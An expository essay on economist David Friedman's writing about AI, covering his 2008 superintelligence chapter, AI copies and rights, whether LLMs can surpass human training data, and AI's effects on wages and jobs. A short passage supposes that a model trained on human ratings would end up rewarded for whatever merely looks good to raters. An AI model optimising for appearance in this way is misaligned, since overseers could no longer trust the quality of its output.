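# David D. Friedman's blog and Substack writing on AI risk and large language models

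## Friedman's view of AI before chatbots

David D. Friedman (born 1945) is an American economist, libertarian writer and retired law professor whose work on artificial intelligence (AI) goes back to at least 2002. He taught law at Santa Clara University until 2017, though his doctorate (University of Chicago, 1971) is in theoretical physics and he never took a course for credit in economics or law. His best-known book, *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), sketches a society in which private markets supply every good and service, including law. While many libertarians argue from natural rights, Friedman compares the good and bad consequences of having a state with those of having none, and he approaches new technology in much the same way.

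Friedman had started his blog, *Ideas*, by December 2005. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy announced it in *New Blog By David Friedman*, as did the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *David Friedman's Blog* (2005). He later also started a newsletter on Substack.

Friedman had already drafted a chapter on AI by the time he began blogging. It was part of *Future Imperfect*, a book about technological revolutions that grew out of a law-school seminar. Each week he presented one technology that he was willing to call world-changing, and the students looked for the legal problems it would raise. He put the manuscript online and asked for comments, as the blog Marginal Revolution noted in its post *Future Imperfect* (2004). A copy of the 2002 draft survives, and it is fuller in places than what he has since quoted from the finished book. Cambridge University Press published the book in July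 2008, more than fourteen years before chatbots became popular.

### What a large language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to predict what comes next in a text. LLMs are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released in November 2022. An LLM contains a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that depends on billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random. During training, the program receives a stretch of text with the continuation hidden and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might follow. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual continuation, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the right answer more probable. It repeats this over more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. To write, the program uses its probabilities to pick the next piece, adds it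 to the text, and repeats the process.

A network with only this training continues text but does not answer questions well. Developers therefore train it further on example answers, replies that people have rated, and problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming. In a 2025 Substack post, Friedman describes only the first stage, in which the network analyses a huge body of human writing to work out how a human would respond to a piece of text.

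### "Dangerous Company"

*Dangerous Company*, the six-page AI chapter of Friedman's 2008 book, begins with an experiment from a thirteenth-century saga. A captured warrior who is about to be beheaded offers to settle an old argument about where consciousness is located. He will hold a knife point down and try to turn the point up once his head is off. The knife falls point down, so consciousness is not in the body. Friedman thinks we know a little more than the saga's warriors did, namely that consciousness has some close connection to the brain and that the brain looks like an organic computer.

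In the draft he draws the obvious conjecture from this, that a person is a program running on a brain. If so, a powerful enough computer with the right software should be as smart as a person. The hard part is the software, and Friedman lists four ways to get it:

- work out how thought works and write the program accordingly, which early AI researchers tried with poor results
- imitate evolution, by varying programs at random and keeping the ones that do best on some test
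- copy the general design of the human brain in hardware and let it learn
- scan one particular brain and run that, which people call uploading

LLMs were not developed by any of these routes, but they support Friedman's point that one need not understand a thing to build it. He says that perhaps no mind can understand anything as complicated as itself, but that this would not stop people from building one, since evolution built human minds with no understanding at all. Engineers train an LLM by setting up a score and a procedure for improving it, without writing down how to reason or hold a conversation.

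The chapter's most memorable argument starts from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate that human-level AI was about thirty years away. If Kurzweil is right, Friedman says, and computers keep doubling in power every year or two (Moore's law), then ten years after they catch up with humans they will be something like 100 times as smart as we are. The draft compares humans at that point to chimpanzees. By 2008 he had added "perhaps gerbils" and the advice that we "had better hope that our new masters like pets".

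How much power grows in ten years depends heavily on the doubling time. Doubling every eighteen months multiplies it by about 100, so this is presumably the rate Friedman had in mind. Doubling every two years multiplies it by only 32, and doubling every year by 1,024, so "every year or two" covers a thirtyfold range. The 2002 draft and the 2008 book both put human-level AI about thirty years off, so the hundredfold machine would arrive around 2042 counting from the draft, or around 2048 counting from the book.

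A bigger problem is that all of these figures measure computing power. Treating them as figures for intelligence assumes that intelligence rises in step with computing power, and Friedman does not argue for that. He remarks in the draft that a computer without software is an expensive paperweight, yet in his ten years of growth beyond the human level only the hardware improves. Running a human-level program on a computer 100 times faster would at least make it think faster, so that it finished a year's work in under four days. That would be formidable, but a chimpanzee that thought 100 times faster would presumably still not learn algebra, and the passage is alarming because of its comparison with chimpanzees.

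For some tasks, extra computing power helps very little. A chess program that examined every possible line of play would need roughly 35 times the power to look one more turn ahead, so a hundredfold increase would gain it less than a turn and a half. The hundredfold figure could also understate progress, because people improve software too, and a program good enough at programming might improve itself. The figure is best read as an illustration of how short the period of rough equality between people and machines might be, a point that holds even if the number is considerably off.

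### Ways out

Kurzweil's remedy, as Friedman reports it, is for people to become computers too, at least in part. Research that leads to advanced AI should also teach us a lot about how brains work, which could let us build much better connections between brain and machine and move part of our thinking onto computers. Friedman's example is multiplying 89,352 by 40,327. To someone with such a connection, the answer is "obviously" 3,603,298,104. That skill is not very useful, but someone who could hand over more valuable kinds of thinking in the same way would become more capable as computers became more powerful.

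Kurzweil's remedy has two problems. First, it needs the brain science to arrive along with the AI, but LLMs arrived without it because their makers trained them on writing and did not need to learn how the brain works. Second, by Friedman's own numbers, a person's brain would contribute only about 1% of the combined thinking if the machine were 100 times as capable. In the draft, Friedman describes more and more of the thinking moving to silicon, until people keep their brains and bodies mainly for sentimental reasons. Whether the remedy has saved anyone by then depends on whether the thing in the computer is still the same person.

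The draft describes two other ways humans might avoid the danger, both of which depend on luck. The first is that the growth of computing power slows or stops before machines reach the human level. It might even stop just at that level, leaving us with "peers but not masters". Friedman can find only one reason to expect this, which is that human intelligence may itself have reached some fundamental limit a few hundred thousand years ago, and he does not find it convincing. The second is that people are not software and consciousness is something like an immaterial soul. He would not bet on that, but he allows that it could be true.

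Friedman does not discuss stopping the machines from being built anywhere in the draft chapter. This fits his general approach to technology. The Cato Institute's page for *Future Imperfect* quotes him as interested in "not what should you stop but how do you adapt", on the ground that people will do whatever they can do. He does consider control in the draft's chapter on nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. There he grants that the case for central regulation looks much better than usual if a talented teenager could end the world from a basement, but he offers smallpox as a counterexample. Governments controlled the defences, decided that the disease was beaten and gave up vaccination, which left most of the world's population exposed if a terrorist ever obtained the virus. The AI chapter has no such discussion, even though its worst case is about as bad.

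### Tools and persons

In a bracketed note to himself between the draft's two lucky escapes, Friedman suggested a third: computers that are superintelligent but have no motives of their own, and perhaps no self-awareness. By 2010 this idea had become half of his analysis. In a lecture at that year's Foresight Conference, which a blogger transcribed as *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), he said that people conflate two radically different ideas of AI.

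In the first, AI as a tool, the program may match human intelligence but is not self-aware and has no purposes of its own. It has no more rights than Microsoft Word. If someone makes too many copies of Word, the right to object belongs to Microsoft. The program's economic effects are those of any machine that takes over work from people. In the second, AI as a person, the program is self-aware and pursues its own purposes. Its interests therefore count, and it may want things that people do not.

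The distinction is useful, but it combines self-awareness and purposes, which could occur separately. Whether we owe a program anything depends on whether it is self-aware, but its purposes matter more to whether it is dangerous. A program might pursue a goal stubbornly and cleverly without being self-aware, and Friedman's two cases have no obvious place for such a program.

Most of what Friedman said about AI as a person concerned wages. He started from a question that the economist Robin Hanson had raised, which was whether David Ricardo's theory of wages would apply to AIs, since they need only hardware and electricity. Ricardo, an early nineteenth-century economist, held that wages tend towards the level at which the working population just maintains itself. If wages rise above that level, people have more children, and the extra workers bring wages down again. The level need not be starvation,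 because workers with expensive tastes will stop having children well before they are that poor.

Friedman's answer depends on who owns the copies. Suppose that whoever creates an AI owns it and keeps whatever it earns beyond its upkeep. In an example with made-up numbers, 1,000 identical AIs each earn $100 a day and cost $60 to run, and one more copy would lower each AI's earnings by ten cents. An owner of ten AIs who makes that copy gains $39.90 a day on it and loses $1 on the other ten, while other owners lose the remaining $99. So the owner makes the copy, other owners do the same, and the number of AIs grows until each one barely covers its costs. The exception is an AI that is uniquely good at something, because its owner can keep copies scarce and the price high.

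If the AI belongs to itself, the outcome depends on what it wants. An AI that owned its copies and did not care about them would behave like the owner above. If each copy had the same rights as the original, the original would gain nothing by exploiting it, and would make copies only if it wanted more of itself to exist. Ricardo could assume that people want sex and children, but Friedman said he did not know what an AI's corresponding desires would be, and that an AI might prefer to be unique.

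### Ten thousand votes

The possibility that AIs could copy themselves had bothered Friedman from the start. In the 2002 draft, he imagines offering an AI a computer for a copy of itself if the copy will work for him for free, twelve hours a day, for a year. Holding the copy to that agreement would be slavery, but nobody would provide the computer if the copy were free to refuse.

He returned to the problem in an essay that Cato Unbound published in 2018 as *Don't Let the Robots Distract You*. He was responding to Saudi Arabia's decision the previous October to grant citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a woman's face. Friedman thought the face was misleading. A robot has one body, as a person does, but an AI is a program, so copying it to a second computer without deleting the original results in two AIs.

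Much of the law assumes that this cannot happen. Friedman imagines an AI that is a citizen of a democracy. Just before election day, it rents ten thousand computers for two days each and loads a copy of itself onto every one. Does it get ten thousand votes? When the rental ends and all but one of the copies shut down, is that mass suicide or mass murder? Does a copy own half of the original's property, and do the original's contracts bind it? Even switching a program off is hard to classify, because the computer's owner might save the program to disk first and might or might not ever run it again. Friedman acknowledges that he offers no answers to these questions.

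He also asks what a programmer may build into such a mind. Rules of conduct written into the code could be like a parent's moral teaching, or like brainwashing an adult. He points out that a child has some control over what to believe, while a program that is not yet running cannot refuse.

Companies that offer chatbots already run many copies of the same trained model at once, so the copying is no longer hypothetical. Friedman's puzzles also assume that the program is a person, and he had no good way to test for that. The best proposal he knew was Alan Turing's, to see whether someone in free conversation with the machine can tell it from a human, but he did not think it was very good. Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist with a simple script, had already produced the illusion of conversation, and he considered Sophia an updated Eliza attached to a mannequin. He expected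 the test to become less useful as programmers got better at writing programs that imitate people.

Rachel Lomasky, an AI practitioner who took part in the same exchange, also used Eliza to distinguish mimicry from real intelligence, but drew a more relaxed conclusion. Lomasky wrote in Cato Unbound's *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives* that Eliza's descendants were still little more than toys after fifty years, and that general intelligence was too far off for anyone to know what it would look like. ChatGPT appeared less than five years later, and the forecast about conversation has held up poorly. Friedman's complaint about the Turing test has become more pressing, since a program trained to continue human writing will sound human whether or not it has a mind.

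## Questioning chatbots, and what Friedman thinks they cannot do

If a chatbot sounds human whatever goes on inside it, a tester has to ask questions that fluent prose alone won't answer. Economics exams already had such questions, and in early 2023 two economists tried their exams on OpenAI's programs. The mistakes they found look a lot like human mistakes, which fits an argument Friedman made two years later that a program that learns from human writing may have no way of becoming much smarter than the people who wrote it.

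### Two economics exams

Bryan Caplan of George Mason University gave ChatGPT one of his undergraduate midterms in January 2023 and marked it 31 out of 100, a D. GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released that March, scored 73 on the same questions, an A on Caplan's scale. Caplan had put the questions online by then, so they might conceivably have been in GPT-4's training data, but it later also got an A on a new midterm.

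In April, Steven Landsburg (2023) reported a very different result in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. On his own exam, ChatGPT scored 0 out of 90 and GPT-4 scored 4.

One of Landsburg's questions shows how this could happen. A competitive industry sells apples and a monopolist sells pears, both at the same price. If you like them equally, which should you buy to conserve society's resources? GPT-4 recommended the apple, but the right answer is the pear. Under competition, the price of an apple equals the cost of producing one more apple, while a monopolist charges more than the cost of producing one more pear. Since the prices are equal, the pear must have cost less to produce. Textbooks associate competition with efficiency and monopoly with waste, and anyone who answers from that association will pick the apple.

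GPT-4 earned an A from one economist and about 4% from another within weeks. The economists may have marked differently, but much of the gap probably comes from the questions. A program that has learned the standard explanations will do well on questions they answer correctly and badly on questions where they are tempting but wrong.

Econlib's *a chat on supply and demand* describes the same pattern in questions about monetary policy, where ChatGPT makes the same mistakes as most students, such as treating a fall in interest rates as a sign that the central bank is stimulating the economy. Rates also fall when the economy is weak and few people want to borrow, which even many economists tend to forget. The post treats the chatbot as a way to find out what economics courses teach badly, a look into "the collective brain of society".

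That is what we would expect if an LLM can only reproduce what people write, including their misconceptions. But it isn't conclusive, because students also fail these questions because they are hard, and any reasoner would struggle with hard questions, however it had learned.

### How much one wrong answer proves

One weakness of exams like these is that the questions and model answers can contain errors, as Landsburg's corrections to his own post show. A question about grocery monopolists in a town left out some information, and his model answer gave a monopoly price of $4 that should have been $7.50. Landsburg replied that he never penalises students for arithmetic slips, and that GPT-4 had by then tried the problem twice and missed all the economics both times. That seems a fair defence of the mark, but if an exam has nine equally weighted questions, one faulty question affects 11% of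 the total.

Chance matters too, because an LLM picks its words by probability and can give different answers to the same question. If a model gets a certain kind of question right four times in five, a person who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing it fail, and may well post the failure online. Chance can also make a model look better than it is. A model that is right only three times in four will get a perfect score on a ten-question exam about 6% of the time.

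The biggest problem is that "ChatGPT" refers to a series of different models. JDH (2024), in *Chatting about math with ChatGPT*, caught an error ChatGPT made while inverting a matrix, a square table of numbers. One method is to compute a second table, the adjoint, and divide it by a number called the determinant. ChatGPT got one entry of the adjoint wrong, so its final answer had the wrong sign. A reader, Rick Stryker, gave the problem to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and it got the entry right the first time.

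Stryker then checked the result. When you multiply a matrix by its adjoint, every entry off the diagonal has to be zero. He asked for one of those entries and got zero. This check takes only arithmetic, so you can do it without an answer key or a better mathematician.

A failed conversation is therefore evidence about only one model, on one attempt, with one wording of the question. You can learn more from a success if the answer is hard to guess and the model could not have copied it. None of the 2023 results can show where LLMs will stop improving, because that requires an argument about how they learn.

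### No superhuman writing to learn from

Friedman offers such an argument in *How Can AI Make Us Worse Off?*, a Substack post from 2025. He first quotes his 2008 passage about computers 100 times as smart as people, and says that ChatGPT and its relatives have made the concern more urgent. He then explains why he is not fully convinced. With one missing step filled in, the training-data argument goes like this:

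1. Developers build an LLM by analysing an enormous body of human writing to work out how a human would respond to a piece of text.
2. A program built this way can get about as good as the writing it learned from, but not much better.
3. No comparable body of superhuman writing exists.
4. So faster computers will make LLMs faster, but "it is not clear that they will get smarter as well".

The argument depends on step 2, which Friedman doesn't state. He offers the conclusion only as one of two reasons for not being entirely sold on the pessimistic scenario, which he says "might happen, might not". He still referred people to the 2025 post in *AMA*, a January 2026 post answering readers' questions, but for what it says about the economics.

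The argument fixes the weak step in the 2008 book, the inference from more computing power to more intelligence. In 2025 Friedman still accepts that inference, but only for an AI that starts as the software equivalent of a human brain. He thinks it sounds plausible that running such software on a much faster computer with a vastly larger memory would produce a superhuman result.

It is unclear why speed and memory should be enough for a copied brain but not for an LLM, since one would expect the same upgrade to do the same for an LLM that had reached human ability. The most charitable answer is that a copied brain could keep learning from its own experience and discover things nobody had written down, while an LLM as Friedman describes it has only its library. If so, the argument depends on whether an LLM can learn from anything besides what people have written.

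Step 2 is weaker than it looks, even for a pure imitator. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model only on records of chess games between weak players, with ratings up to 1000. The model played at a level of about 1500, high enough to expect roughly 95% of the points against the best players it had learned from. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the group's most common move in a position is often better than a typical member's choice, and a model that always picks the most probable move avoids many of the blunders. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not show the same gain, apparently because their games were less varied. Averaging also cannot remove an error that nearly everyone makes, and the apple question may be an example.

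Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, makes the more basic objection that human writing contains many things its writers could not have predicted. The results table of a physics paper records what the apparatus did, which may have surprised the physicist who typed it up. To predict that table, a program would need to understand the apparatus better than the physicist did. Training is not guaranteed to get a program that far, but the training task can require more than human ability.

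### Learning from a checker

The more serious problem is that step 1 describes only the first stage of training. By 2025 developers were putting a great deal of effort into a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training procedure rewards its successes.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem. A checking program compares each final answer with the correct one, and gives a reward of 1 to the single correct attempt and 0 to the rest. In a common version of the method, each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, which here is 1/16. The successful attempt therefore scores +0.94 and each of the others scores −0.06. The procedure then adjusts the network's numbers to make the steps of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failed attempts slightly less likely. After many rounds on many problems, the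 model succeeds more often. Nobody has to show it a good solution, as long as there is a way to recognise one.

Human writing still matters a lot as a starting point. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Training on text makes early successes common enough to learn from, and developers can then move to harder problems as the model improves.

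Machines had surpassed human examples in this way well before chatbots. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by starting with random moves and playing only against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. It had no examples of superhuman play to study, but it could learn from its own games because the rules determined who had won.

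The Chinese company DeepSeek did something similar with an LLM in January 2025. It took a model that had only learned to predict text and rewarded it for correct final answers and for laying out its work in a set format. The model had no human solutions to copy during this stage, but its success rate on a difficult American high-school competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

Those competition problems do have human solutions, however, and Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) made a good argument that this kind of training adds less than it seems to. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, letting each try a problem many times. The trained models did better with a single try, but the original models solved as many problems or more when given a few hundred tries. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly made models reliable at things they could already do occasionally.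 That would have supported Friedman's view, since whatever a model can do occasionally presumably came from its library.

### New results in mathematics

A solution to an open mathematical problem is a better test, because no human text contains it. Mathematical proofs can also be checked unusually strictly. A proof written in a formal language such as Lean spells out every step, so a small program can verify it without anyone having to understand the idea behind it.

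Some problems need even less, such as finding how many equal balls can touch one ball of the same size without overlapping. In three-dimensional space the answer is 12, but in most higher dimensions nobody knows. Anyone who claims to have fitted in one more can list the balls' positions, and a computer can check the distances between them.

These cases were part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) took the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most and counted 32 resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. Brute-force searches for counterexamples don't explain most of the AI results among the top 300 problems. Only a fifth of those results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

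No human text contained the new answers, so step 2 looks wrong for an LLM that works with a good checker. The results also cast doubt on Friedman's distinction between faster and smarter. A faster computer lets a system like AlphaEvolve test more candidates, so it has more chances to find one better than anything people have published. More computing power also allows more practice during training, which changes what a model can do on each attempt.

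A defender of Friedman could reply that getting from 592 balls to 593 by trial and error took a lot of patient searching, not superhuman intelligence. This is partly right, and people also chose the problems and wrote the programs that scored the answers. But mathematicians had used computers on problems like these for decades, so searching alone probably doesn't explain the result, and the LLM also had to make good suggestions.

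### Work without an answer key

The training-data argument is stronger for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as judging what makes a good research question or which of twelve findings belongs in the first paragraph of a report. Developers then have to rely on human examples and ratings, or on another model's ratings, so human judgement may again limit what the model can do.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found a gap of this kind in programming. For *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), its researchers gave 18 tasks from real open-source projects to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks. But the researchers read through code that had passed and judged none of it ready to use as it stood, because of problems such as thin testing and poor code quality. Writing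 code that other programmers will be glad to maintain is harder to reward in training than passing tests, because there is no such simple score for it.

Results like this are the best evidence left for Friedman's argument, but they support a weaker claim than his. If human writing limited what models could do, one would expect them to improve to about the level of the best human writers and then stall. METR's agent was still below the level of the projects' own programmers, so its performance can't show where any such limit lies. The test was also small, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the cautions about Landsburg's exam apply to it too.

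Even a model trained on human ratings could in principle surpass its raters, because many people can recognise a better essay than they could write, or tell which of two plans is more sensible without being able to draw up either. It could keep improving this way until the raters could no longer tell which of two answers was better. Training would then reward whatever looked good to them.

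## How AI could leave people worse off through jobs and wages

An AI can take somebody's job by doing the work acceptably for less money, even if it doesn't surpass the best human writers. The economic part of *How Can AI Make Us Worse Off?* therefore matters even if LLMs never become superhuman. In it, Friedman treats AI as a tool in a world where people own all the machines and make all the decisions. He thinks it is obvious that AI can make people better off, and asks how it could make them worse off.

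### A century of change in a decade

Friedman points out that farming went from about half the labour force to just over 1% in a little more than a century, with no apparent effect on overall employment. Machines can therefore take over a great deal of work without reducing the total number of jobs. But people still have to change jobs, and AI may force them to do it in a decade instead of a century. If cars and trucks become self-driving, many drivers could end up substantially worse off. Friedman expects consumers to gain more than the drivers lose, but admits that this "may be little consolation to them".

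The speed matters because it affects how many people have to leave an occupation in mid-career. Farming went from 50% to 1% of the labour force in 110 years, losing about 3.5% of its remaining share each year. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of farmers retire annually, so much of the decline could happen through farmers retiring and their children choosing other work. An occupation that shrank that much in ten years would lose about a third of its remaining share every year, and most of the people leaving would be in mid-career.

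Changing jobs in mid-career seems to be expensive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs see signs of lasting losses among workers displaced by AI, and that workers aged 35 and over are doing worst.

### Half the pay at a quarter of the prices

How badly a displaced worker does also depends on prices. Friedman's example is someone who has to take a job at half the old pay when everything costs a quarter of what it did. That worker can buy twice as much as before.

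Lower prices can make up for lost wages only if AI makes nearly everything cheaper. Suppose driverless trucks are the only new machines and they lower overall prices by 3%. A driver whose pay halves can then buy only about 52% of what he used to. The machines also have to be much cheaper than the people they replace, since a machine that is only slightly cheaper still replaces the worker but hardly lowers the price. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that automation could be good for workers only if it vastly outperforms them.

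Housing may not get cheaper along with other things, because AI cannot make more land where people want to live. Suppose the worker on $1,000 a week spent $300 on rent and $700 on everything else. After the change, the worker earns $500, rent is still $300, and everything else costs $175, which leaves $25. The worker is slightly better off rather than twice as well off, and a 10% rise in rent would leave them worse off than before.

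Wider automation lowers more prices, but it also leaves fewer existing jobs to move to. Friedman does not expect this to be a problem in the long run, because he thinks new jobs will appear alongside the new technology and the work that people still do will expand as more workers become available for it. But this adjustment takes time, and the change might be unusually fast.

One prominent forecast so far puts the pace of job change well below a century's worth in a decade. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations within ten years. That central estimate is about 6% of the labour force, while farming's share fell by an average of four or five percentage points a decade. However, only about one in seven of the workers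 who have to leave could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining.

### Ricardo changes his mind

Even if everyone finds another job, workers may get a smaller share of what the economy produces. A self-driving truck replaces a driver's labour and human capital (the skills that make that labour more productive) with ordinary capital. This raises the demand for capital and lowers the demand for labour, so Friedman expects the return on capital to rise and the return on labour to fall. That would benefit people who own wealth, or who are willing to consume less now to accumulate it, and hurt people who have only their labour to sell.

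Friedman found the same idea in David Ricardo, whose theory of wages he had already applied to AIs that copy themselves. *Technology, Capital and Skills* (Krugman 2026) recounts that Ricardo dismissed worries about machinery before Parliament in 1819. Two years later, Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his main book and admitted he had been wrong.

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo uses stockings to explain why he once thought machines would not reduce the demand for labour. If a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings and people want only twice as many, some of the workers will lose their jobs. But the capital that employed them still exists, and he had assumed that its owners would want to use it to employ workers making something else. His mistake was to suppose that whenever a country's net income (the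 part that goes to landlords and capitalists) increased, its gross income (the whole product, which also supports the workers) would increase too.

In his main example, a capitalist with £20,000 spends £13,000 a year on wages and makes a profit of £2,000. One year he has half his men build a machine instead of producing food and other necessities. At the end of the year he is as rich as before and has made the same profit, but £7,500 of his wealth is now a machine. After taking out his profit he has only £5,500 left for wages, so the demand for his workers' labour falls by more than half.

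Friedman quotes a simpler case from the same chapter, in which a farmer replaces men with horses. Ricardo gives only some of the numbers, so the following figures are an illustration. A farm's 100 men eat 100 units of grain a year and produce 120. The farmer then replaces 50 of the men with horses that eat 50 units, and output rises to 125. Ignoring what the horses cost to buy, incomes in units of grain are:

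| | Farmer | 50 men who stay | 50 displaced men | All people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the horses | 20 | 50 | 50 | 120 |
| With horses, displaced men out of work | 25 | 50 | 0 | 75 |
| Displaced men earn 0.95 units each elsewhere | 25 | 50 | 47.5 | 122.5 |

The farmer buys the horses because his surplus rises from 20 to 25, even though total human income falls from 120 to 75. Once the displaced men find other work, the total is higher than at the start, but the men are still 5% worse off. The farmer could give them 2.5 units to cover their loss and still be 2.5 ahead, but nothing in the market makes him.

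The men who kept their jobs may also end up worse off. If others will work for 0.95 units, the farmer can cut his own men's pay to 0.95 too. All 100 men then earn a total of 95 units instead of 100, and the farmer gets 27.5. Labour's share of human income falls from 83% to 78%, even though everyone is employed and the economy is richer.

Nassau Senior, an early critic, replied in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that a machine which consumes goods that workers use lowers wages in general only if it consumes more of those goods than it produces. If 50 men could raise 60 units without the horses, the horses add 65 units and eat 50, so by Senior's test they would not lower wages in general. But the extra grain belongs to the farmer, and the displaced men get some only if he, or someone he trades with, has a use for their labour.

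Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He argued that larger profits lead to more saving, which eventually employs more workers, and that if a country refuses machines, its capital will go abroad and employ none of the country's workers. He also thought new machinery is discovered gradually, so it mostly affects where new savings go rather than pulling existing capital away from workers. That last point is much less reassuring if AI brings about the change in a decade.

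*Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) gives a more optimistic version of the argument about saving. It shows that, under plausible assumptions, new technology raises average wages if investment goods such as machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as the data suggest they have. But many workers can lose even when the average rises, so the truck driver could still be worse off.

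### Skilled and unskilled wages

Friedman suggests that AI could also lower the wages of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, because it replaces human skill with computer skill. Skilled workers earn more, so this would narrow the income gap among workers even as the gap between workers and owners of capital widened.

That kind of equality may not help anybody. Suppose a translator earns $40 an hour and a warehouse worker earns $20. If AI makes the translator's training worthless, the translator may have to look for warehouse work, and if enough translators do the same, the warehouse wage would fall below $20. A translator with no savings would also move from the winning side to the losing side, because the training was their only capital.

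Early evidence points the other way. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations using records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. In the occupations with the most AI use, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and there was no significant effect for top earners. In the McKinsey forecast, too, over 70% of the declining employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs.

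I would not put much weight on one investment firm's study, especially since low-paid workers got unusually large raises after the pandemic and some of the slowdown may be those raises ending. But Friedman's prediction assumes that AI will mainly replace skilled work. Much of what LLMs do well is routine office work that was never highly paid, and a skilled worker who uses AI to get more done may become more valuable.

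### If machines did everything

Friedman then considers the extreme case, in which robots do everything that people do now, though he does not expect this soon. Technology has so far mostly replaced human bodies and only begun to replace human minds, which left people plenty to do, but he says this is changing. With full automation, all income would come from owning capital, raw materials and land, unless governments redistributed some of it. In a more plausible version, people would keep a few jobs, perhaps raising children and giving back rubs.

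Friedman argues that people could be worse off in such a world even if they ignored the robots and made what they need the old-fashioned way. They would still need land, raw materials and tools, and would have to outbid the robots' owners for them.

Suppose an acre yields $1,000 worth of food when robots farm it and $600 worth when people farm it by hand. If the robots cost $100 to run, their owner could pay up to $900 in rent, while hand farmers could pay at most $600, their whole crop. People who already owned the acre could still farm it themselves or, better still, rent it out and buy more food than they could have grown. A group that owned only its own labour would have no land to farm or rent out.

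This answer also weakens Friedman's preceding claim that goods in such a world would be very cheap because otherwise people could still compete in making them. People can compete only if they can get the inputs. Where land or materials are scarce, the robots' owners face no competition from people who cannot afford any.

### Could workers opt out?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) argues that workers as a group cannot lose in this way. It models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computers, given enough computing power. Suppose a small but representative group of workers moves to a "no-AGI zone" and works as people did before AGI. Because the group has the same mix of skills as the old economy, its members produce as much on average as workers did then.

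Suppose the average wage was $200 a day before AGI and $150 after it. Moving 1,000 workers to the zone would cost the rest of the economy $150,000 a day in output and produce $200,000 a day in the zone. In a competitive economy, somebody would already have taken advantage of that $50,000 gain, so the average wage cannot have fallen below $200.

The result is about total wages, so workers with a particular skill can still lose when computers take over the last task that made it scarce. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income goes to zero because computing power keeps growing while the value of human work is limited by the cost of having a computer do it. Workers as a group end up no poorer than before AGI, but the owners of computers get almost everything else.

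The best reply is that workers need more than their own skills to produce anything. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof assumes computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to compete with the AGI economy for them, and the argument fails for the same reason the hand farmers cannot rent the acre.

Friedman thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI could help expand the supply of these things. He also points out that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But "we" includes landlords and tenants, and Friedman's concern is people who own no land.

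Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also call the gains to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers start from a partly automated economy. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

Friedman seems right about what markets alone would guarantee to people who own only their labour, but redistribution could change the outcome at a fairly low cost. If output were ten times what it is now, 5% of it would equal half of today's output. Thompson and colleagues worry that redistribution might not happen, because the shareholders of AI companies might have overwhelming political power.

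### American jobs in late 2026

The US labour market does not yet look like the one in Friedman's argument. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add over 90,000. But a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so the cut is indistinguishable from no change. The country also needs fewer new jobs to keep people employed because its workforce is ageing and immigration is lower.

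Pay looks worse, because hourly earnings rose by 3.0% over the year while inflation was near 4%, so an hour's work bought about 1% less. These figures don't show that AI is the cause, but the lower prices that would compensate displaced workers have not appeared across the economy.

The most suggestive numbers concern office work. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers behind these figures estimate that there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued, mainly because companies hired fewer people. They name AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, which seems too early for AI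 to have started it.

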